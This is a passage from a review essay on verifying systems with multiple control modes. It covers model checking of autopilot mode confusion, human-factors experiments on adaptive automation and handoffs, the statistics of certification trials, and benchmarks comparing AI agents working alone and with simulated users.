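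Leveson and Palmer had already analysed the same incident by hand and proposed a repair. Capture would stay armed until the aircraft reached its altitude, and ALT CAP would only determine how it levelled off. Rushby added this repair to his model and searched again. The original surprise was gone, but he found a new one that the unrepaired model did not have. If the pilot armed capture and then selected ALT HLD, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, while the pilot still expected capture to work. Rushby found the same flaw in Leveson and Palmer's own specification.

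He therefore changed the model so that ALT HLD suspends capture without cancelling it. The next search found a third mismatch. If the pilot presses the capture button again while the aircraft is levelling off, the pilot believes that capture is off, but the aircraft levels off anyway. His last change made the autopilot ignore the button in ALT CAP. The search then covered all seven reachable states (three ordinary pitch modes with capture on or off, plus ALT CAP with capture on) and found no mismatch.

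The recheck is better evidence for the method than the original discovery, because Rushby knew about the incident before he built the model, but nobody had reported the flaw in the repair. Others, including Campos and Harrison (2001) in *Model Checking Interactor Specifications*, have demonstrated their own techniques on the same NASA simulations, and their results should be discounted because the incident was already known. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change might interfere with other goals of the autopilot, but a careful review by hand had not shown them how. Tate and colleagues count a repair as evidence of dependability when the fault disappears and no other oracle detects a new one, and this repair would have failed the second condition. However, Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, so the new mismatches he found in the model may not exist in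 the MD-88.

The final repair is also less complete than it looks. In the model, a single rule describes how the capture button affects both the autopilot and the pilot's belief, so Rushby blocked both effects when he blocked that rule in ALT CAP. The modelled pilot therefore never wrongly concludes that a press in ALT CAP has turned capture off, even though the belief is supposed to leave that mode out. A real pilot could press the button and draw that conclusion, which would recreate the third mismatch. To prevent this, the designers would need to lock the button physically or make it obvious that the press had no effect.

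### Does the display show enough?

So far the modelled pilot has a perfect memory. Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's belief about capture at any time. The search found many mismatches. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot consult it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct when it mattered, which was after each action the pilot took.

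Degani and Heymann asked more generally whether a display gives operators enough information to predict what the machine will do next. According to Bolton and colleagues' description of Degani and Heymann's procedure, the analyst draws the machine's states and sorts them into classes that the operator must be able to tell apart. An algorithm then merges states within a class wherever this creates no inconsistency. The display has to convey the resulting simplified machine, and the operator has to understand it.

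To illustrate the test for merging, suppose the drone has a "resume" button that returns it to its previous mode, and the screen shows only the current mode, "shared control". Pressing the button makes the drone fly by itself if it came from autonomous inspection, but removes the obstacle protection if it came from manual control. The display fails the test because it looks the same in both states, although the same action leads from them to modes that the pilot must tell apart. The pilot should not have to remember the previous mode. The designers can show it on the screen or remove the button.

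An interface can pass this test and still surprise people. The MD-88's annunciator panel showed the pitch mode and whether capture was armed, the only two variables in Rushby's model of the autopilot. Anyone who had read the panel and understood the autopilot could have predicted what the vertical speed wheel would do. But the captain had a tenth of a second to read the panel. Rushby's forgetful pilot checks the light and acts in a single step, so nothing in the model can change in between. A more realistic version would make checking and acting separate steps and let the aircraft enter ALT CAP between them.

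### Model sizes and run times

Each of Rushby's searches took a quarter of a second or less, but his models had only 7 to 14 states. He notes that analysts of hardware and communication protocols routinely search tens of millions of states.

Bolton (2012) tested a larger model, of a radiation therapy machine with a weak electron beam mode and an X-ray mode that uses about 100 times the current. In X-ray mode a metal spreader has to be in place to protect the patient, so the beam must never fire at X-ray power without it. This rule held as long as the operator followed the correct procedure, but failed when Bolton let the operator make one error. In the failing case, the operator selects X-ray by mistake, goes back, selects the electron beam, confirms, and fires after the spreader has moved away but before the power has dropped. Bolton changed the interface so that the beam is not ready until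 the power is correct, and the rule then held with up to four errors.

| Model | What the human may do | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-88 autopilot, final version (Rushby) | Act on the belief model | 7 | 0.23 s |
| Radiation machine, original (Bolton) | Follow the correct procedure | 1,648 | 0.90 s |
| Radiation machine, redesigned (Bolton) | Make up to one error | 114,708 | 47.06 s |

Between the two radiation models, the number of states grew about 70-fold and the time about 50-fold. Nearly all of this growth must come from allowing for error, since the redesign added only one condition. In separate benchmarks, Bolton found that the number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed, and faster when the operator had more actions to choose from. With eight errors and 16 actions, one small model needed more than his computer's 16 GB of memory.

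These figures measure only the effect of added errors and actions, but the effect of an added mode is easy to estimate for the drone. A model that records the current mode, the previous mode and the mode the pilot believes is active has 4³ = 64 combinations with four modes and 5³ = 125 with five. If it also records whether the pilot is watching, whether the drone is hovering, cruising or braking, and the four wind strengths and three light levels used earlier, the totals are 4,608 and 9,000. The fifth mode nearly doubles the model, but both versions are tiny compared with what model checkers can handle. Checking the extra mode therefore takes little computation, whereas testing it physically took 26,955 extra trials in the previous section's calculation.

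The number of rules can also grow with the number of modes. In another study reviewed by Bolton and colleagues, Campos and Harrison checked that the user of a syringe pump could get from any of its 54 interface states to any other. This required one property for each ordered pair of states, or 54 × 53 = 2,862 properties, which would be tedious to write by hand. All of them held.

State-space explosion returns when the model includes continuous quantities. Bolton and colleagues report that the techniques of the time could handle about half a dozen continuous variables at most. The drone's position and velocity in three dimensions would use all six, leaving none for wind. There has been some progress, such as an analysis they cite that included continuous quantities and found a known fault in the speed protection of an older Airbus A320.

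Analysts usually replace such quantities with a few categories. Rushby's model represents altitude only through two events, nearing the target altitude and reaching it. The model allows the aircraft to reach the altitude before nearing it, which is impossible. This looseness cannot hide a violation of a safety property, because the looser model includes every sequence that a stricter one would allow. It can make the search report a problem that could never occur, in which case the analyst has to tighten the model.

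The same idea can be used to handle a neural network. Nobody can write the drone's obstacle detector as a handful of states, but a model can let the detector either detect or miss an obstacle at any moment, and the search then tries both. The proof covers how the rest of the system responds in either case. It doesn't show how often the detector misses, and it fails if a miss always leads to a crash.

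In *Formally verifying human-automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) combined separate models of the operator and a programmable device. The later review reports that adding a model of the operator's task can reduce the total number of states. The task model excludes everything the operator would not do, so the search can skip it. The reduction may not occur with several operators. The proof also depends on the analyst being right about what operators would not do.

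### Which human does the proof cover?

The review by Bolton and colleagues describes a model of a car with cruise control. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches the cruise control on. When another car merges from a ramp, the driver accelerates to get ahead of it. Then a traffic light turns red and the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator, expecting the car to roll to a stop. But it only slows to the cruising speed and goes through the red light.

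The search found this sequence because the modelled driver does not remember that the cruise control is on. The check would have passed if the analysts had given the driver a perfect memory, and it did pass when they added an indicator light that the driver checks. The model checker's output would be the same for both changes, although the perfect memory would only have hidden the hazard, while the light removed it, provided that real drivers look at it.

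Analysts can take the operator's beliefs from interviews, questionnaires or training manuals, but each source has problems. A manual describes what pilots should believe, and an interview captures what one pilot remembers on one day. Finite state machines also differ from real mental models, which are incomplete, unstable and hard for their owners to "run", according to the psychologist Donald Norman, whom Bolton and colleagues cite.

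One response is to give the modelled operator realistic flaws. Javaux started with everything an operator needs to know about an autopilot, then let the seldom-used parts fade. The resulting modelled operator became confused in rare situations. This approach is promising for systems with several modes because pilots have the least practice with the modes they use only when something has gone wrong.

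Analysts can also model what the operator is trying to do instead of what they believe about the machine. Bredereke did this for telephones. A caller who knows how to put people on hold may put a friend who is in trouble on hold to call an emergency number for advice. Some telephone systems do not let callers put an emergency number on hold, so the caller cannot get back to the friend with the advice. The caller is mistaken about a procedure, and a check that only compared the displayed mode with the mode the caller believed was active would miss this.

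Bolton's method of generating errors has gaps too. It lets the operator omit, repeat or replace an action, but not act too early or too late, so it does not cover a drone pilot who takes control two seconds after the handover. The search also abandons any path that reaches a situation for which the operator has no procedure, even though a real person would do something there, possibly the wrong thing. The method therefore produces no result for handovers in unforeseen circumstances, which are among the cases a tester would most want to check.

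Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, reviewed models of people from psychology, engineering and computer science, with single-pilot aircraft as one of the intended uses. They conclude that the human is harder to model than the machine or its surroundings. Many of the models rely on hidden states such as workload, trust, boredom and situation awareness, which researchers find useful for prediction but cannot define precisely or measure directly. Workload has no generally accepted definition, and both too little and too much of it can impair performance. Wang and Pinto also object that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as a protection against the machine's failures. They want the analysis to include operators' own failures, such as mode confusion.

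Rushby has a good answer to some of this, because he was looking for faults rather than proving that there were none. If a belief that a sensible pilot could hold leads to a surprise, the design deserves another look, whether or not most pilots hold it. This argument justifies examining every mismatch the search finds. But if the search finds no mismatch, it shows only that one modelled pilot, with one set of beliefs, is never surprised. An authority would be making a serious mistake if it took that as proof that real pilots will not be confused.

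In their appendix on formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of systems, including model checking), Tate and colleagues describe these methods as the only robust way to analyse and verify future autonomous decision-making. A page later, they acknowledge that the methods may not be enough for the most complex systems, partly because people and machines work together in them. The second position is easier to defend, because formal methods are well suited to mode logic, which engineers write down anyway, but poorly suited to human behaviour.

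### Combining proof, simulation and physical trials

Rushby points out that real test pilots, unlike modelled ones, can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He argues that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial exploration of the real system. His evidence comes from hardware and communication protocols, where there are no people to model, so it may not carry over to cockpits. He recommends the method as an addition to experiments with people, not a replacement for them.

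Engineers can use all three kinds of evidence on the same system. For the drone, they would first use a model checker to search a simplified model of the drone and pilot for any sequence that breaks a rule for shared control. They would then replay those sequences, along with many randomly chosen flights, in a simulator with wind, momentum and radio delays. Finally, pilots would fly the most worrying sequences with the real drone, next to a padded mast where a collision does little damage.

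The results are most informative where they disagree:

- The model checker finds a violation that the simulator cannot reproduce. The model may allow something physically impossible, like arriving before coming near, and the engineers should tighten it. But the simulator may also lack a feature of the real drone, so they should find out why before they dismiss the violation.
- A rule holds in the model but fails in the simulator. The model has left something out. If the display reaches the pilot half a second late, for example, a model without delays will miss every problem that this causes.
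- A rule holds in both but fails with real pilots. The pilots are doing something that the modelled pilot never does. The engineers add that behaviour to the model and search again, which shows where else it could cause trouble.

Agreement between the three is stronger evidence than any one of them alone, because they have different weaknesses. But they can still share a mistake. If the list of rules omits something important, such as how close the drone may come to a bystander, all three will pass a drone that flies too close. They also depend on each other's inputs more than it may seem. For example, an engineer who believes that pilots always look at the screen will probably build that assumption into both the model and the simulator.

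*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines a model checker with a simulation of pilots and automation to find surprises early in aircraft design. Bolton and colleagues report that other groups have built tools that let people operate a formal model as if it were the finished product. Researchers can then compare the modelled operator's behaviour with people's and correct the model before anyone relies on a proof about it.

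Bolton and colleagues also found little or no work on deriving workload, situation awareness or trust from a formal model. A model checker can show that a pilot who reads the display will know which mode the drone is in, but only tests with pilots can show whether they read it when they are tired, busy or bored.

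## Experiments with human operators

Experiments replace the modelled operator with real people and measure how well they perform. When a system has several modes, the result combines the benefit of using whichever mode suits each part of the job, the time and attention each switch takes, and the effort of keeping track of which mode is on.

These effects can cancel out, as invented figures for the inspection drone show. Suppose autonomous inspection produces usable photographs on 95% of calm days and 70% of gusty ones, manual control produces them on 85% of both, and half of all days are gusty. Pilots would succeed 82.5% of the time with only autonomous inspection, 85% with only manual control, and 90% with both modes and a perfect choice between them. Suppose also that pilots change modes in flight on half of the days, which lowers the success rate on those days by 4 percentage points,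 and that they are wrong about the mode on a tenth of the days, which lowers it by 30 points. Averaged over all days, these losses are 2 and 3 points, which brings the success rate back to 85%. An experiment that compared only the totals would show no benefit from the second mode, and the designers could not use it to decide whether to remove the mode, smooth the change or improve the display.

Researchers could separate the effects by comparing four groups. One would use a single mode throughout. Another would use the best mode for each part of the job, with a rest between parts. The other two would change modes mid-task, one with a clear announcement of each change and one without. The experiments below each lack at least one of these groups, so they can separate only some of the effects.

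### Who decides when to switch

One of the strongest recent experiments on how control should pass between pilots and software is *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. They used a simplified cockpit simulation, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which one person does four jobs at once: keeping a drifting circle on a target, responding to warning lights, balancing fuel tanks and answering radio calls. When the predicted workload was too high, software could take over whichever job would reduce it most. The researchers had calculated workload scores in advance for all 192 combinations of tasks, because they did not think it was yet feasible to infer a pilot's state reliably from signals such as heart rate.

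Each aviator completed four sessions. In two, the software took over tasks by itself (a forced handoff), and in the other two it made a recommendation and the aviator decided (a voluntary handoff). The researchers also varied how much the display showed about the automation.

Aviators understood the situation much better with voluntary handoffs (partial eta squared = 0.63). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, excluding variation from other sources, including stable differences between the aviators. It therefore tends to be larger than it would be in an experiment that gave each person only one condition. Voluntary handoffs had no clear effect on workload (0.07), even though they gave the aviators an extra decision to make.

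Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust (0.34), but this result is harder to interpret because it depends mainly on where the aviators looked. With voluntary handoffs, they spent less time watching jobs that the software was doing, but their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ reliably. Looking away frees attention for other work if the software is reliable and is complacency if it isn't, but the eye movements would be the same in both cases.

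*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) reports a factory experiment in which 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. In the adaptive condition, the robot changed its speed according to how close the person was. In the adaptable condition, the person set the speed with buttons, and in a third condition the speed never changed. People in the adaptive condition were fastest in every trial and reported being more absorbed in the work. Those in the adaptable condition reported more autonomy but also heavier demands. Assembly time depends directly on the robot's speed, so the adaptive condition's lead may come partly from the speeds the software set rather than from people working better. With an average of nine people per condition, Berretta and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and do not say which condition was best overall.

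The results of the two experiments may be compatible. The factory robot changed how fast it did its own part, while the cockpit software changed who did which job. A machine could reasonably change its own pace without asking but need the operator's consent to reassign jobs, unless the operator is incapacitated or too slow to respond. Neither experiment tested this rule directly.

In a review by Gloria Calhoun, cited by Berretta and colleagues, publications on adaptive automation outnumbered those on adaptable automation, in which the operator makes the changes, by ten to one. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results are a reason to prefer adaptive automation to no adaptation, but not to adaptable automation.

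Vogl and colleagues' experiment also cannot show that changing modes is worthwhile, because all four sessions had adaptive automation. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares switching with always-human and always-autonomous control, and finds that switching regulates a drone's altitude better. However, it relies on a mathematical model of when the human would intervene.

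### What it costs to know the mode

Vogl and colleagues found that the fuller display, which showed the automation's state and its reasons, increased workload (0.35), the opposite of what they had expected. With this display, the aviators were also much worse at handling several tasks at once, understood less of what was happening, and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Their ratings of their own awareness did not differ reliably between displays, so asking them which display kept them better informed would probably have missed the problem. Vogl and colleagues recommend the sparser display for demanding phases of flight, with explanations available on request.

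The formal analyses of displays, which this seems to contradict, only check whether the necessary information is there. They don't account for the effort of reading it, which someone doing four jobs at once has to make repeatedly.

The fuller display combined the automation's state with its reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing which jobs the software is doing from the effect of reading why. The result is therefore not evidence against a simple mode light. A drone pilot might benefit from a large label that says "manual control" and still do worse with constant updates about the obstacle detector.

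Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, compared three levels of explanation. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while looking for threats, and a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. About two-thirds of its suggestions were correct, and participants had to reject the others. Each participant saw no reasons for the suggestions, some reasons or more detailed ones. Those who saw some reasons did best. The most detailed explanations made performance worse again and made participants more likely to accept bad suggestions.

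Giving operators too little information also causes problems. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes remote control of a two-armed robot, where software adjusts its help to the operator's emotional state. According to the paper, operators who are unaware that control has shifted can tense their muscles against the machine until they adapt. A pilot in shared control might similarly push harder on the stick because the drone has started to resist. If the drone then returned full control without warning, the extra force would cause a sudden movement towards the obstacle.

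### Automating a task or changing how to do it

A system can also help an overloaded operator without taking over any work. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) compared the two approaches in a pilot study. The study used an enlarged version of the same task battery, with each task on its own screen so that participants had to walk between them. Sensors recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and neural networks used these to estimate workload every five seconds.

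When three estimates in a row indicated overload, or predicted performance fell too low, the system could automate the jobs that the participant was not doing at the time. It could also change the communication channel, for example by giving an alert by sound instead of on a screen, or by letting the participant retune the radio by speaking instead of using a mouse. Changing the channel leaves the same person in charge of the same job, so it does not create a new interaction mode in the sense used here.

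Ten of the 18 participants had no adaptation. The other eight spent half of the session with both kinds of help and the other half with only one kind. The results under overload were:

| Help available | Overall score (0 to 1) | Time with fuel levels in range | Time to answer a radio call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 68% | 9.8 s |
| Automation only | 0.77 | 93% | 5.1 s |
| Channel changes only | 0.72 | 99% | 4.4 s |
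| Both | 0.66 | 61% | 3.5 s |

Channel changes alone raised the overall score from 0.56 to 0.72. Heard and colleagues consider this a fair comparison because participants in the two conditions had the same active tasks. The result suggests that researchers could easily credit adaptive autonomy with a gain that a better interface would produce by itself. The difference matters to manufacturers because a new way to enter a radio frequency needs far less testing than a new way to divide authority.

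The data are too weak to show that the two kinds of help interfered with each other, although the last row of the table might suggest it. The overall score averaged only the active tasks, which differed between the adaptive conditions, and Heard and colleagues say this confounds direct comparisons between them. They also report no significance tests for performance. The radio times make the spoken method look better than it was, because the system only detected that someone was speaking and assumed they had said the right frequency.

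The evidence on workload is also mixed. During overload, participants with adaptation rated their workload at 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 18.7 for those without it, a statistically significant difference. In a questionnaire after the session, however, the two groups gave almost identical ratings, 60.2 and 60.0.

### What a change leaves behind

The system waited for three estimates in a row so that the automation would not turn on and off with every estimate. Heard and colleagues warn that frequent switching can add to workload, because the operator has to keep reassessing which jobs are theirs. But waiting too long leaves the operator overloaded. They expect the right interval to depend on the job, so evidence from one system may not transfer to another.

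Operators' workload can also depend on how many robots they supervised earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt and Landowska (2026) varied the number of robots that people supervised from one episode to the next. After a small reduction, people still felt some of the workload of the larger swarm. After a large change in either direction, this carry-over was weaker, as if people had started afresh. Small changes in swarm size had little effect on objective performance.

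That experiment varied the workload, not the mode. But if mode changes have similar after-effects, the same mode will feel different depending on what came before it. Designers can make the modes independent by clearing the drone's memory at every change, but the pilot will remember the earlier modes, so the drone could still need tests of longer sequences with people.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

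Experiments that compare fixed amounts of automation have a longer history and raise a different concern, that a mode which helps while it works may leave the operator less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they defend their 2014 meta-analysis of it, led by Onnasch.

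The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments. For each one, the researchers ranked the systems by how much they automated and correlated this ranking with the results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when more automation always goes with a better result and −1 when it always goes with a worse one. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation had failed and people had to take over. Situation awareness, meaning how well operators know what is going on, also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), though the results were inconsistent across experiments.

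The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. For the inspection drone, the boundary would lie between software that marks possible cracks on the pilot's screen and software that decides where to fly next. If the pilot may have to take over suddenly, this finding is a reason to leave the pilot some part in choosing what to do.

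These correlations do not show how large the gains and losses are. The researchers ranked results by statistical significance, since few of the experiments reported effect sizes. But the decision to add a mode depends on size. If automation raises routine success by g and lowers success after a failure by L, it improves the average only when the probability of failure is below:

g / (g + L)

With a gain of 5 percentage points and a loss of 40, the failure limit is 5/45, or about 11% of missions. Most automation fails much less often than that, so it would easily pass on average. It could still be unacceptable if the lost missions are the ones in which people die.

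Keeping a person involved in one decision may preserve some of their alertness. In one condition of *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Both automated conditions led to less tracking error than manual control.

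Which functions are automated matters, as well as how many. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) compared four ways to divide a physical task that required control of both position and force. When the person controlled position and the robot controlled force, people rated the robot's usefulness at 1.04 on a scale from −2 to 2. With the roles reversed, the rating was −0.01. The robot took over one function in each case, so counting automated functions would not distinguish the two designs. These ratings are opinions, not performance scores, but they are consistent with Johnson and colleagues' objection to levels of automation.

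### Does the trade-off hold for trained crews?

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) points out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Two of these found no relation between automation and routine performance, one found a strong positive relation, and one found a strong negative relation. Only one measured how people performed when they had to return to manual control, and it found no effect.

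*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A plant valve failed, while the automation, which helped operators follow procedures, kept working. Working automation might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. They also object that in the awareness test, operators identified which plant measurements were important rather than reporting their current values. There were only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

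Given the first objection, the evidence does not show that trained crews escape the trade-off, but the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning found in the meta-analysis remains. The two sides together have very little evidence about how experienced operators perform when the automation itself fails, the case a certifying authority would care about most. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work.

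*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings of earlier driving experiments as mixed. Some experiments found that partial automation led to a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Is the team better than its better member?

According to the IDA appendix, a person and a robot can together succeed more often than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

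Combining people with AI reduced performance when the task was to make a decision, but combinations did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text. Adding the AI helped when people outperformed it on their own, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them made the result worse, presumably because they often overruled it when it was right.

The IDA example belongs to the favourable case because people were still better than robots at recognising objects in 2016. As machine vision improves, the same division of work could become unfavourable. For example, a drone pilot who checks every crack the software reports is useful while the software makes more mistakes than the pilot. Once the software makes fewer mistakes than the pilot, these checks could reduce the number of cracks they find together.

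However, the comparison does not suit every kind of teamwork. In the IDA example, the distant person has a hard dependence on the robot's grip, so the team will almost by definition outperform the person working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings are more relevant to soft dependences, such as a second opinion. Even for these, most of the evidence is about decisions rather than shared control of a moving machine.

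### From an experiment to a certificate

Most of these experiments test which of several designs is better on average. An authority has to decide whether one design is good enough in each condition in which people will use it. A mode that helps in calm air but not in wind needs different limits from one that helps equally in both. Statisticians call a difference in benefit between conditions an interaction, and detecting one takes many more participants than detecting an average benefit.

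Suppose researchers divide N pilots equally between two modes and two kinds of weather, so that each pilot flies in one of the four combinations. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores within each combination. The average benefit of the better mode is the difference between two halves of the sample, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is:

2σ / √N

The interaction is the benefit in calm air minus the benefit in wind. Each of these benefits comes from only half of the pilots, and subtracting one from the other adds their uncertainties. The standard error is:

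4σ / √N

The uncertainty in the estimated interaction is twice as large as the uncertainty in the average benefit. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average benefit takes four times as many pilots as detecting the average benefit itself. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many.

If a mode adds 15 points in calm air and 5 in wind, its average benefit is 10 points and the interaction, the difference between the two benefits, is also 10. With benefits of 12.5 and 7.5, the average is still 10 but the interaction is only 5. If 10 points is half a standard deviation, researchers need about 125 pilots for an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 500 for the 10-point interaction and about 2,000 for the 5-point one.

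Vogl and colleagues tested each of their 24 aviators in all four conditions. This removed stable differences between people from the comparison, so the researchers could detect interactions with a small sample. The design reduces the number of people needed to detect any effect, but an interaction still requires four times as many as an average effect of the same size. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach significance.

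People get used to a system over repeated sessions, and some systems also adjust to them. Berretta and colleagues found that trust in the robot rose over time until it was similar across conditions. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, short laboratory trials limited how far the software could adapt to each person. Short experiments probably overestimate the difficulty of changing modes, because the changes get easier with practice. They probably underestimate complacency, which can build up over months in which nothing goes wrong. Because these errors work in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct for them with a single safety margin.

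The volunteers differ from the eventual users too. Heard and colleagues' participants were 25 on average, and seven were graduate students in robotics. Vogl and colleagues tested real aviators, but all had avoided alcohol for 24 hours and caffeine for 16, and all said they were alert. They were also busy during the sessions, so the experiment provides little evidence about pilots who are tired or bored. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most were laboratory studies with limited relevance to real settings.

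Rare failures are the hardest to study. If the automation fails in 1 session in 1,000, an experiment with 24 pilots and four sessions each has only about a 9% chance of including at least one failure. Researchers therefore cause failures on purpose. But a pilot who has met one failure will expect another, so each pilot can be surprised only once. If all 24 pilots handle their first failure correctly, researchers can conclude from the zero-failure formula, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 12% of similar pilots would mishandle it. To bring that limit below 1%, they would need 299 pilots, all responding correctly.

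## Tests of AI agents with real and simulated users

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to pursue a goal, for example by running code, editing files or changing a customer's booking. Agents are much cheaper to test than drones. Few drone makers could recruit 299 pilots to study one kind of failure, but testers can run an agent on thousands of tasks overnight, and a second language model can play the user.

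Many published scores come from unattended runs, in which the agent receives a full description of the task and works alone until a program checks the result. These scores are a poor guide to how the agent performs in other modes. If the agent asks questions, its success depends on what the user knows and how clearly they answer. If it waits for approval, the user has to notice bad actions and reject them. In a shared workspace, the user may have changed a file since the agent last read it. The unattended score can therefore be too low or too high for another mode. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks alone would complete 80% with a user who corrected half of its failures, but only 48% with a user whose unclear instructions made it fail a fifth of the tasks it would have completed alone.

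Usage figures rarely show whether agents needed the human help they received. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use coding agents, states that over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours "involved" one or more human interventions. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that these successes "required" intervention. The news report is close to the spirit of the original, since OpenAI adds that agents still require significant human steering. But the figure measures how often people stepped in, and some of the tasks might have succeeded anyway. It also depends on software that judged whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed.

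People step in for many reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Finding out how many of OpenAI's tasks needed a person would require running the same tasks again without one.

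### The same tasks with and without a user

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for customer service. It extends τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline, a language model plays the customer, and only the agent can change anything. The new telecom tasks give the simulated customer a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as switching aeroplane mode on or off. To restore a customer's mobile data, the agent may have to enable roaming in the company's records and then talk the customer through the settings on the phone. A program combined small faults into 2,285 such tasks and checked that each could be solved. Barres and colleagues tested agents on a balanced sample of 114, running each task four times.

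In a second setting, the agent worked without a customer. It received a ticket that summarised the problem and the criteria for success, and it operated the phone itself. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 52% of the tasks alone and 34% with the customer. One based on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, solved 67% alone and 42% with the customer. Both agents solved over a third fewer tasks with the customer than alone.

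Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination, but the simulated customer's mistakes probably contributed. Annotators read 50 telecom conversations and found three (6%) in which the customer made the task impossible, for example by contradicting its own goal. If that rate holds for all the tasks, such mistakes account for at most about 6 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop.

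The agents had trouble working out what to do as well as communicating with the customer. In a third setting, the agent received the full list of actions that would solve the task and only had to carry them out with the customer. Both models did better than in the normal setting, especially o4-mini. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, the agents almost always failed with the customer and often failed without one.

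The drop is consistent with Tate and colleagues' claim that joint work should achieve more, because the experiment does not measure anything a partner might add. The simulated customer has no knowledge or skill that the agent lacks, and the unattended agent can press buttons on the customer's phone, which a real company usually cannot do. In coactive design's terms, the experiment removes a hard dependence and measures how much that dependence had lowered performance.

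Both models date from April 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). But a higher score with the customer would not show that the drop from coordination had shrunk, because the score without the customer may have risen just as much. Measuring the change would require running both settings on the same model.

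### Collaboration on open-ended work

Users have more to contribute when a task depends on their own preferences or knowledge. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) used three such tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing a table of data. They compared autonomous agents with collaborative ones, which could also send messages or wait for the user. The user and the collaborative agent could each act in a shared workspace without waiting for a turn.

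In the simulated version, a language model played a user with preferences and knowledge that were missing from the initial request, and the agent had 30 steps to deliver a result. The table compares an autonomous agent based on GPT-4o with a collaborative one that chose at each point whether to act, send a message or do nothing. Each cell gives the autonomous agent's result first. The last column multiplies the other two, so undelivered work counts as zero.

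| Task | Delivered | Quality of delivered work (0 to 1) | Quality with undelivered work as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87% → 74% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% → 89% | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues emphasise that collaboration improved the work that the agents delivered. But this does not help users who receive nothing, such as a traveller who gets no plan. By the stricter measure in the last column, collaboration improved GPT-4o's score only on the related-work task. By that measure, all four language models they tested scored lower on data analysis with collaboration, though some only slightly.

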